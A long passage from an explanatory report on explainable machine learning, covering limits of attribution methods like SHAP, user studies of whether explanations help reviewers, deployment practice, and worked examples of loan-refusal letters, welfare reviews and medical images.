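Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the efficiency condition from the section on Shapley values. They call a method linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

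The user sees the attributions for one case and has to choose between two descriptions of how the model responds when one input changes within some range. For example, the risk may rise with the input or fall. Specificity is the chance of choosing the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of choosing the second when that is true, each measured on the worst model for the user. The theorem states that

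specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better result than chance.

For example, suppose a lender's model uses only income. The applicant earns £30,000 and has a risk of 42%, and the reference person earns £50,000 and has a risk of 22%. An explanation that satisfies completeness must attribute the whole 20-point difference to income, however the risk varies between those two incomes. In one model, the risk falls steadily by 1 point per £1,000. In another, it rises to 45% at £33,000 and then falls to 22% at £50,000. A £2,000 raise would lower the applicant's risk to 40% in the first model and increase it to 44% in the second, but both explanations attribute 20 points to income.

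Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result in a similar way. They fix the model's behavior near the applicant, then change it elsewhere to give the attribution any value they choose. The proof requires inputs with more than a few possible values, a reference that includes cases outside the range, and a class of models flexible enough to include the altered versions. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify, but the small credit model does not, because its inputs are three yes-or-no facts.

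The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any particular lender's model has such bends. To test ordinary cases, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, including one on credit approval, and explained 20 cases per network. They used the explanations to judge whether raising an input by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but not on images. The experiments did not include boosted trees, so a lender that uses them would have to run its own tests.

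Extra information can rescue the inference. If the user knows that the model is linear, the attributions reveal how it responds. If she cares only about very small changes, the gradient is enough. Otherwise she can run the model on changed inputs. Suppose that the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, and she wants to know whether changing one input by up to δ ever moves the output by ε or more. If she tries n random values in that range, she never raises a false alarm, and her chance of finding a real effect is

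1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L at 1, δ at 5% and ε at 1%, five runs find the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it takes about 20,000 runs to have over a 90% chance of finding the effect.

### What the reader must already know about the model

Günther and colleagues ask more broadly whether an explanation reveals anything about the model beyond the prediction. The reader starts with a set of functions that the model might be and keeps those that match the applicant's prediction. She then keeps only those that also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the set less complex, which they measure by how well its functions can fit random labels. The explanation "your risk is 42% because the model gave 42%" is perfectly faithful but uninformative,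 because it rules out only functions that the prediction had already ruled out.

The lender that uses only income again provides an example. If the reader knows that risk is a straight line, one slope of −1 at £30,000 tells her the risk at every income. Now suppose the model adds a tiny ripple:

risk = 72 − x + 0.1 sin(50(x − 30))

where x is income in thousands of pounds. The ripple never moves the risk by more than a tenth of a point. Yet the slope at £30,000 is now +4, which suggests that earning more increases the risk, while a raise of £1,000 actually lowers it by about 1 point. A reader who knows only that the model stays close to a straight line learns nothing useful from the slope.

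The conditions differ by method:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | slopes are limited and change slowly |
| Marginal SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
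| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | no such condition needed |
| Counterfactual found by an ordinary search | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited, or the output changes slowly and the new score is given |
| Counterfactual proven to be the nearest | – | no such condition needed |

The perfect anchor and the nearest counterfactual require no such knowledge because each describes a whole region. If the nearest accepted file is a certain distance from the applicant's, the model must refuse every file closer than that.

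Limited depth is less reassuring than it sounds. The proof for SHAP uses at least 2ᴷ test points for a tree of depth K, which is over a million at a depth of 20. Two hundred boosted trees with six tests each can be equivalent to a single tree 1,200 tests deep. An explanation counts as "informative" if it rules out something substantial, even if an applicant can't use it.

The definition can also be too strict. The applicant learns from an ordinary counterfactual that one other file would have been accepted, which may be all she wants to know. Günther and colleagues reply that an explanation method can't be judged on isolated cases, because it has to test the model on other inputs to produce an explanation. Their argument is strongest for an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about the model as a whole.

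They suggest that developers disclose how simple the model is, or the region in which an explanation holds. Günther and colleagues later proposed explanation cards that describe this region. One card, based on a decision tree for German loans, tells an applicant to save 100 marks. It adds that saving more also works, that the advice fails if she opens a checking account, and that housing and other loans make no difference. A lender can derive such statements exactly from a small tree, but they are harder to establish for a large model. An interested party can also supply deliberately misleading explanations, so an auditor needs more than the explanation, such as access to the model and the data.

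### Equally accurate models, different reasons

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model that the lender happened to train. The section on altering inputs gave two formulas that produce the same risk for every real applicant, but the main reason is the missed payment under one formula and the debt under the other. Practitioners can't use a test of faithfulness to choose between those explanations.

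Models with similar accuracy can reach the same decision about a person by relying on different inputs, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. The paper also warns that different attributions do not prove that the models work differently, since the attribution method may have caused the difference. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review, reports that equally good models often produce conflicting attributions. A lender cannot rule out such conflicts by checking that its models refuse the same people. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites evidence that differences in models' predictions are a poor guide to differences in their reasons.

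The credit study with known log-odds divided the inputs into six groups and recorded which group got the largest attribution for each applicant. The first group did for 26% of applicants under the boosted trees and 23% under the true log-odds, and the differences for the other groups were smaller. So at least 3% of applicants would get a different main reason from the boosted trees than from the true log-odds, although the two are almost equally accurate. Choosing different reference applicants changes the main reason for at least 10%. Both figures are minimums because applicants who switch in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

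*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) proposes combining several models, which made explanations agree more in its experiments. The lender would also have to make its decisions with the combined model, or the explanation would describe a model the lender does not use. The paper also warns that periodic retraining can make the inconsistency worse. An applicant refused this year because of her missed payment could be refused next year because of her debt, even if nothing on her file had changed.

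## What explanations do for the people who use them

An explanation can pass every test in the previous section and still be no help to the loan officer who reads it. Experiments have measured several kinds of help:

| Outcome | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Whether people can predict the model's output for a new case |
| Trust | Whether they say they would rely on the model, or how closely they follow it |
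| Confidence | How sure they say they are of their own decision |
| Accuracy | Whether their decisions are right |
| Speed | How long each decision takes |
| Ability to contest | Whether a decision subject can find an error and get the decision changed |

An explanation can improve one outcome for its users and leave another unchanged or worse. Early experiments mostly asked whether people found explanations understandable, trustworthy and easy to use. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) pointed out that favorable answers do not show that people will notice when the model is wrong.

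### Eight versions of Shapley values and 3,735 reviews

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured most of these outcomes together in 2026. They had 37 people review 3,735 cases from five data sets, which covered card payments, German loans, home-equity credit, income and maternal health. The screen showed the model's risk score and the facts of the case. Except in a control condition, it also showed a bar chart of the four largest attributions, with reason codes written from them. The attributions came from one of eight versions of Shapley values, chosen at random, and everything else on the screen stayed the same. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

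The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. It compares accuracy and confidence with seeing no explanation, and clarity with the average explanation.

| Source of the replacement values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual cases | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| The average of each input | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
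| Cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Zero for each input | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Each input drawn separately from the data | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| All cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Any value in the input's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence, with odds ratios of 1.49 to 1.58, and another's ratio of 1.30 was borderline. If a reviewer feels strongly confident about 40% of her cases without explanations, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 51%. Explanations did not reliably save time either, and the version that used zeros made the typical review 16% slower.

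The accuracy results are less precise than they may look. If people were right 80% of the time without explanations, the best result in the table would be compatible with accuracy anywhere from about 77% to 87% with explanations. The study therefore gives a lender no reason to expect explanations to improve decisions, but it does not rule out a useful gain.

Two of the versions that raised participants' confidence were also the ones the software computed least accurately. The fast network that estimated the attributions agreed with KernelSHAP on the most important input only 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version. So participants grew more confident after reading explanations whose main reason was often wrong even by the method's own definition.

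Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, which means relying on a system's output without checking it enough. Their evidence is indirect, since people can become more confident without accepting more wrong predictions. Participants did make far more mistakes when the model's score was far from the truth, but this could be because they relied on it too much or because those cases were hard for both the participants and the model.

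### Good test scores did not mean clear explanations

In the same study, none of the standard quality metrics tested was associated with participants reporting greater clarity or confidence. The version that used zeros scored best on the deletion test, and the version that used cases within a range of scores scored best on the insertion test, but participants rated these two the least clear of the eight. Explanations that concentrated on a few inputs, which designers often assume are easier to read, were associated with lower confidence.

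Developers can still use the metrics to find faults in an explanation method, but they have to test separately whether it helps reviewers, because a faithful explanation can be confusing. Greater confidence among reviewers is not a sign of a good explanation if their accuracy does not also rise.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, though many of the others knew machine learning or Shapley values well. The sessions could not show how reviewers' habits change over months of use. Five of the seven researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection firm, and the card-payment data are proprietary. But Feedzai has little to gain from reporting that explanations failed to improve accuracy, and the researchers have published the review records, so others can check the analysis.

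### Seeing the weights did not help people catch mistakes

Earlier experiments had already distinguished between understanding a model and using it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the model's weights. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

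People who saw the weights of the two-fact model predicted its output best. But they followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model followed theirs, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who had seen the model's weights corrected this price less than those who had not. A second experiment with prices a tenth as high gave the same result. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made better estimates than people with one.

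Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights gave people so much to read that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. Two further experiments support this. When people had to estimate every price before they saw the model, those shown the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note on the screen pointed out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. A loan officer might do better if she wrote down her own view of a file before opening the score, but the participants were members of the public paid a flat fee, so she may behave differently.

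### Agreeing more with right and wrong predictions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with experiments that had found explanations helpful. In each one, the model alone was more accurate than people were with its explanations. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, for example, they were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that makes people agree with such a model more often will improve their accuracy, even if they cannot tell its correct predictions from its wrong ones.

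The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test, and paid bonuses for accuracy. One group worked alone. Everyone else saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words LIME had marked as important.

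On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the model's confidence, and 88% when people also saw LIME's highlighted words. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks, even when a person had written the explanations.

Explanations did change how people behaved. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, the net effect is

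change in accuracy = a · r − (1 − a) · w

where a is the share of cases the model gets right, r is the rise in people's agreement with its right predictions, and w is the rise in their agreement with its wrong ones. Suppose r is 2 percentage points and w is 10. With a model that is right 84% of the time, the two effects cancel almost exactly. With one that is right 95% of the time, accuracy rises by 1.4 points, although people have become worse at spotting its mistakes.

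Bansal and colleagues also tried to reduce this over-reliance by highlighting evidence for both the model's answer and the opposite one when the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They may have learned to doubt the model without being able to find the right answer themselves.

The book reviews were an exception, where explaining the answer raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the model's mistakes and stopped relying on it.

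### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Hospital clinicians have more expertise than crowd workers, so they might be expected to reject an implausible explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They saw two cases without a model's predictions and six with them. In three of those six, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

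| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heat maps (points) | Change with heat maps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The changes are measured from an accuracy of 73.0% without any model. With the biased model, the heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the lost percentage points, with a 95% interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. The recovery could have been chance. Heat maps may have helped somewhat, but they probably did not undo most of the harm.

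The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in patients who did not have it. The explanation was faithful in these cases and the fault was visible, but clinicians had to infer that a highlighted bone meant the model was responding to age.

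### Where explanations helped

Heat maps worked much better in a factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had Siemens workers look for defects in photographs of electronic products, and American radiologists look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Everyone saw the model's score, and a random half also saw a heat map. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective cases people caught and the share of sound cases they passed.

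| | Score only (%) | Score and heat map (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 |
| Factory workers: followed right predictions | 93.5 | 98.6 |
| Factory workers: overruled wrong predictions | 86.4 | 96.9 |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Radiologists: followed right predictions | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Radiologists: overruled wrong predictions | 57.7 | 50.8 |

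The factory workers who saw heat maps followed more of the model's correct predictions and rejected more of its wrong ones than those who did not, without taking longer. Nearly three quarters of the workers with heat maps did better than the model alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

The radiologists gained for a different reason. They followed more of the model's right predictions, but they also accepted more of its wrong ones, as Bansal's crowd workers had. Their accuracy still rose because the model, at 82.2%, was more accurate than radiologists who saw only its score. The heat maps did not help them find more lesions, since both groups found 90.4% of them. The share of healthy X-rays they correctly passed, calculated from these figures, must have risen from about 68% to 77%.

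The factory workers could check the heat map in a way the radiologists could not. Each worker had a photograph of a faultless product to compare with the highlighted area, and a missing component is easy to see when you know where to look. A radiologist still has to decide whether a highlighted shadow is a lesion. This may be the most important difference between the experiments, although none of them tested it directly. It suggests that "missed payment in March" is more useful to the loan officer than "17.5 points", because she can look up the payment.

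Other medical results are weaker. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only 15.7% of the studies it reviewed as having a low risk of bias. In one of the reviewed studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the important areas. The prediction produced nearly all of the improvement, and the last 0.8 points could have been chance. If the experiment had not tested the prediction without the map, the whole six-point gain would have seemed to come from the explanation.

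Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, are more favourable to explanations but harder to apply. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports one that covered 44 studies from nine papers and found that people performed better when they had explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report the largest recent one, for which they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

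That last result does not show that attributions help a loan officer. Vaccaro and colleagues included only generative AI and excluded simple predictive models. They also compared results across experiments, so the experiments with explanations may have had easier tasks or better systems. They describe the analysis as exploratory and call for controlled experiments.

### What would help the person who was refused

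Unlike all these reviewers, the applicant already knows the decision. She wants to know whether it was a mistake and what she can do about it. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 79 evaluations published from 2019 to 2024, of which 29 tested specialists, 33 the general public and 17 both. A member of the public who is paid a small fee to judge a stranger's case is not in the applicant's position, because they have no refusal of their own to overturn.

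Two results tentatively favour counterfactual explanations. The medical-imaging review describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical training saw counterfactual images, LIME explanations or a type of heat map. The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. In the study by Binns and colleagues, one participant approved of a counterfactual explanation for a refused loan. Neither result shows that people would act on a counterfactual explanation or could tell whether it was true.

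Applicants also differ in what they can read. Only one of the 79 evaluations included people who reported impaired vision. Most explanation methods present their results as charts or coloured images, and a bar chart of attributions is no use to an applicant whose screen reader cannot describe it. Peixoto and colleagues held a session with people who had lost some or all of their sight, and their early findings suggest that simple explanations are easier than detailed ones to follow without sight.

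Testing whether a letter helps people act requires a harder question than whether they like it. If the letter tells an applicant that clearing her debt would have been enough, she can repeat this without understanding anything else. A researcher could instead ask her whether she would be accepted if she only waited until her job tenure was no longer short. In the small credit model, she would not be, because her risk would still be 38%.

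It is easy to measure whether people accept a refusal, and a firm has an obvious interest in reducing complaints. But acceptance can reward the wrong letter. Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them only because it recorded somebody else's missed payment, and tries three letters. These numbers are invented:

| Letter | Appeals from the 50 refused by mistake | Appeals from the other 950 | People who accept the refusal |
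|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no reason | 10 | 190 | 800 |
| Correctly names the missed payment | 40 | 60 | 900 |
| Falsely names short job tenure | 2 | 48 | 950 |

If the lender measures acceptance, the false letter does better, because short job tenure sounds reasonable and most of the people refused by mistake have no reason to look for the error. The accurate letter leads to 40 justified appeals, compared with two for the false letter. To find out which letter helps people contest a decision, a researcher has to include cases with known errors and count how many the recipients find.

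## Choosing a method and putting it into service

Explanations of individual decisions have mostly gone to the engineers who built the model, and seldom to the people affected. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 30 of those people discussed how their organisation used explanations. The most common users were engineers, who checked before launch whether a model relied on sensible inputs. Loan officers, content moderators and other specialists were the next most common.

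### How organisations choose

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed a firm that explains credit models for financial institutions. The firm preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations were often counterintuitive. This is a weak reason, as discussed in the section on testing explanations. Risk analysts reviewed the Shapley values before launch and loan officers could see them, but the firm did not yet show them to borrowers.

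An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium. Influence functions took too long to compute, and they often picked out very unusual drivers who influenced everybody's premium. A third organisation was developing counterfactual explanations to help people correct errors in applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme.

Practitioners often choose an explanation method for convenience, according to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues. The 34 respondents who used post hoc methods could give several reasons for their choice. Eighteen (52.9%) picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 (47.1%) because it was popular, and only 10 (29.4%) because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number said explanations had helped them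 significantly, but people may misjudge whether an explanation helped if they cannot check it.

The sample is small, and 24 of the 34 respondents worked in academia, so the figures describe researchers better than banks. The survey's organisers also acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

Dhaini and colleagues found a similar pattern in interviews with 15 specialists in text models, of whom eight used SHAP and seven used LIME. Interviewees from industry complained of slow computation and unmaintained software libraries. Verma and colleagues report from their own experience that developers had no established procedure for using explanations to debug or monitor a model.

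### Poverty estimates in Costa Rica

Welfare agencies in developing countries often lack reliable income records, because most people there work informally. They instead estimate a household's income from facts such as its schooling, housing and possessions, using a model trained on survey data that includes both these facts and income. Carrillo and colleagues built such a model, and social workers in Costa Rica used it when assessing households.

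The team tried linear regression, single decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. They kept boosted trees, which were the most accurate, because every readable model was substantially worse. Accuracy mattered a lot because earlier research by some of the same people had suggested that better models could reach nearly a million more poor people in two countries for the same money. But the readable models they name are older kinds, and an additive model with pairwise terms might have come closer to the accuracy of boosted trees, as it did in several comparisons in the section on readable models.

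To explain an estimate, the team's first program replaced one fact about the household with each value found in the data, recorded how much the estimated income changed, and averaged the changes, weighting each by how common the value was. Applied to the small credit model, this method attributes 20 points of the applicant's risk to the missed payment, 16.1 to the debt and 2.4 to short job tenure. These add up to 38.5, although her risk is only 28.75 points above the average, because the program counts some of the joint points twice, as other one-at-a-time methods do.

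The larger problem was that the program created people who could not exist. When it changed a household member's schooling, it could produce a ten-year-old with a graduate degree. The model had never seen such a child, so its income estimate for that household was close to arbitrary. The team changed the program in four ways:

1. It divided people into eight groups by age and by whether they worked in the formal sector. After changing one fact, the program found the group that the altered person now belonged to and redrew closely related facts to suit.
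2. It changed facts in pairs and gave common pairs more weight. A household of ten people with one bedroom therefore counted for little.
3. It took the replacement values only from households below the poverty line, so that the numbers compared each household with poor ones.
4. It averaged the results within groups of inputs, such as assets or occupation.

Each change has a drawback. Redrawing related facts gives an input some credit for the facts that change with it. Removing only the applicant's missed payment lowers her risk by 25 points. If the program also redraws her debt from people with no missed payment, her risk falls by 31.5 points on average, and the extra 6.5 points come from the change in debt. Changing inputs in pairs takes far more computation. For 15 inputs with ten values each, it takes 10,500 predictions, compared with 150 for changing one input at a time.

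Averaging within a group dilutes a strong input if the group contains many weak ones. The team therefore compared each household's group average with those of poor households, since the weak inputs dilute both in the same way.

Social workers saw the result on one screen. The left panel showed the national distribution of income per person, marked with the household's estimated income and its recorded formal income. It also gave the date of the information and listed any missing facts. A radar chart on the right compared the household with the median poor household on housing and services, assets, occupation, and social and demographic characteristics. A social worker might see, for example, that the model put a household above the poverty line because its assets suggested more income than the assets of 95% of poor households did.

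The date and the list of missing facts may have been as useful as the chart, because a social worker can ask whether someone still has the job they had three years ago. Carrillo and colleagues, who built the system, report that social workers often combined the model's reasons with what they knew about the family. They report no controlled test of whether this improved decisions.

### From model inputs to a letter

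Similarly, before a lender can explain a refusal, it has to undo the encodings of its inputs, such as a row of yes-or-no columns for occupation or a logarithm for income, because an applicant can do nothing with "occupation, column 7: 2.1 points". Carrillo and colleagues recommend changing the applicant's original answer and then re-encoding it, so that all the columns change together. If a lender has only a separate attribution for each column, it can add them up.

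Before computing any attributions, the lender should also choose the reference and should group overlapping inputs, such as counts of missed payments over six months and over twelve months.

Someone who knows both the law and the product can then write a sentence for each group of inputs, and one for each strong interaction. Each sentence should name something the applicant can look up. "A payment missed in March on your credit card" is more useful to her than "payment history".

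With each decision, the lender should store the file exactly as the model received it, the versions of the model and the explanation software, the cut-off, the reference, the settings and random seed, and the letter. An appeal can easily come months later, and if the lender has retrained the model by then, it may be unable to reproduce the explanation without this record.

Before launch, the lender should test the whole process on cases with known answers. If its software explains the small credit model's decision using no problems as the reference, the applicant's attributions should be 17.5, 15.5 and 4. If the debt ranks first, somebody has probably swapped two columns or used the wrong reference. The lender should also plant errors in test files, such as somebody else's missed payment, and check whether the letters mention them.

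Finally, the applicant needs a way to correct her file, and the lender has to rerun the model after each correction, because a corrected file doesn't help her if the refusal stays in place.

### Explanation cards

An explanation can be correct and still lead its reader to a wrong conclusion. Günther and colleagues therefore proposed explanation cards in 2026 that set out which conclusions are safe. Their card for a German loan applicant, described in the section on testing explanations, advises saving 100 marks and gives the conditions under which that advice holds. It also shows that other applicants are refused for the same reason, and get the same advice, if they are under 26.5 and have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings.

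The software reads these conditions from the decision tree. It finds a file that the lender would accept and looks up that file's leaf. Every file in the leaf gets the same decision, so the tests on the path to the leaf are exactly the conditions for the advice. To find similar applicants, the software starts with everyone in the applicant's own leaf and keeps only those whom the same change would move into the accepting leaf.

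A card for the applicant in the small credit model could be complete. Clearing her debt gets her accepted even if her job tenure is still short and the missed payment stays on her file. Everyone else the lender refuses has the same two problems and could be accepted in the same way. This holds as long as the model and the cut-off stay the same.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative, in the technical sense explained earlier, if all files in some region around the suggested file get the same decision as it does. It is also informative if the person's own file is surrounded by a region of refused files that the same change would get accepted. For continuous models, a counterfactual with neither region is uninformative, even if going further in the suggested direction always works. The guarantee is modest because a region can be too small to be useful, but the card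 shows the applicant how large it is.

Their second card is for a doctor who sees SHAP values from a model that predicts heart disease. The software finds the 50 patients most similar to hers and plots their SHAP values for each input. It adds a line through the points, and two dotted lines that show the largest and smallest change in the prediction when it varies that input for those patients. The doctor can treat the plot as a rough guide to how the prediction changes with that input only if the dotted lines are close together. In one example, SHAP values seemed to rise with age although the patient's prediction fell.

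Two results support this card. If no SHAP value changes by more than a known tolerance within a region, the prediction cannot change by more than the sum of the tolerances. With ten inputs and a tolerance of 0.02 each, it stays within 0.2. The other result concerns how nearly the model is a sum of separate effects:

mean squared error of the best such sum ≤ d²ε

Here d is the number of inputs, and ε is the largest average variance that remains in any input's SHAP value once that input's value is known. With ten inputs and ε = 0.0001, the typical error is at most 0.1.

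The first result requires the tolerances to hold for every possible patient in the region, but the software checks only 50, so a new patient could fall outside the dotted lines. The region can also be broad. In one example, the "similar" patients are men aged 29 to 62. The loan card has neither weakness, because its conditions come directly from the tree. Günther and colleagues designed the cards for tabular data, not images, and left user studies to future work.

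### The methods compared

Carrillo and colleagues rated how badly 14 model-agnostic methods are affected by unlikely or impossible synthetic inputs. They gave ten the worst rating and none the best. The worst rating seems harsh for prototypes, which can be real cases, but it is a fair warning about most of the others. In the table, "cost" means the computation needed to explain one case.

| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Cost | Main assumption | Typical failure | Suitable audience |
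|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard, small tree or additive model | How does the calculation reach this result? | The model itself | Almost none | People understand each input | Too many terms, or terms that can trade points | Anyone, if the model is short |
| One-at-a-time changes, ICE curves | What happens if one fact changes? | Inputs and outputs | Low | The altered record could exist | Counts joint effects twice or misses them | Developers and reviewers |
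| LIME | Which inputs matter near this case? | Inputs and outputs | Often 5,000 model runs | A simple model fits well nearby | Changes with kernel width, bins and seed | Developers |
| Anchors | Which facts are enough to fix the decision? | Inputs and outputs | High | Synthetic inputs resemble real cases | A long rule that covers few people | Reviewers and decision subjects |
| Shapley values, marginal | How do the inputs share the difference from a reference? | Inputs and outputs, or the trees | Low for trees, high for many inputs otherwise | The reference is the right comparison | Hides joint effects and tests impossible people | Analysts who write reason codes |
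| Shapley values, conditional | Which inputs carry information about the prediction? | Inputs, outputs and data | Very high | The estimated relations between inputs are right | Credits inputs the model ignores | Auditors looking for indirect discrimination |
| Counterfactual search | Which changes would have altered the decision? | Inputs and outputs, or the model for an exact search | Low to very high | The distance measure reflects real effort | Impossible or outdated advice | Decision subjects |
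| Causal recourse | Which action would alter the next decision? | The model and a causal model | High | The causal equations are right | Wrong side effects | Advisers |
| Neighbours and prototypes | Which past cases are similar? | Past cases | Low | The distance measure captures relevant similarity | A misleading resemblance, or a breach of privacy | Staff who may see the records |
| Influence functions | Which training cases shaped the prediction? | Weights and training data | High | A small adjustment imitates retraining | Picks out unusual cases | Developers checking data |
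| Integrated gradients | How do pixels or words share the difference from a baseline? | Gradients | Moderate | The baseline represents absence | Gives no credit to inputs that match the baseline | Developers |
| Grad-CAM | Where in the image is the evidence? | The network's layers | Low | A coarse map is enough | Shows where but not what | Developers, and radiologists who read the image first |
| Reasons written by a language model | What reason does the model produce? | Text in and out | One model run | The reason matches the computation | Plausible but false | Nobody, until someone has tested the reason |

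### A refused loan

Suppose the lender has compared a readable model with boosted trees on its own data and found that the boosted trees make clearly better decisions. The refused applicant wants to know the main reasons, what she could change, and whether her file is right. No single method covers all of this. The lender can rank the reasons by marginal Shapley values against a recorded reference, and search separately for feasible changes that would lead to acceptance. In the small credit model, the results would support this letter:

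> We refused your application because your file shows a missed payment in March and high debt. Neither alone would have led us to refuse. If you clear the debt and apply again before 31 March, we will accept you under our present rules, even if you are still new in your job. If you tell us the missed payment is not yours, we will reassess your application.

The letter contains no attributions. The firm that explained credit models had considered wording such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Worded that way, the letter would attribute 47% of the applicant's result to the missed payment when comparing her with someone who has no problems, and 53% when comparing her with all applicants. Neither figure would help her get the loan or find an error.

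### A welfare review

In a welfare review, the social worker can question the family and visit the home, so she benefits most from an explanation that shows her where to look. Grouped attributions that compare the family with poor households suit this purpose, if she can open each group and see the facts behind it. If the assets look high, she may find that the list includes a car the family sold last year. She can then correct the file and run the model again.

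Counterfactuals are risky here as advice. A family may well have qualified without a refrigerator, but nobody should encourage them to get rid of it. The agency can still search for counterfactuals internally to find refusals that depend on a single fact, and check that fact first.

An agency like Costa Rica's could also run the missing test fairly cheaply, because the survey households' incomes are already known. It could give social workers a sample of these households, with the estimate for every household and the explanation for a random half, and count how often they correctly identify the poor ones in each half. Some of the files should contain deliberate errors.

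### A medical image

The radiologist mainly wants to know whether the network is right about this patient, and heat maps have been poor at showing that. The hospital should therefore first test the network on its own labelled images and adjust the cut-offs. If it also shows heat maps, radiologists should read the image first and then use the map to check for anything they overlooked. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a map that correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist has already found but adds nothing about the diagnosis, the risk factors or what to do next.

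Heat maps are more useful to the network's developers. One company told Bhatt and colleagues that its detector for raised cheeks focused on the mouth, probably because people raise their cheeks when they smile. An X-ray network can learn similar shortcuts. But the company's engineers had to inspect the maps one video at a time and found no useful way to combine them across 100 million frames. A hospital with a large archive would have the same difficulty.

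The patient may have no use for the map. It would help her more to hear from the radiologist what the scan shows and how often the network's warnings are false at that hospital.

### What disclosure costs

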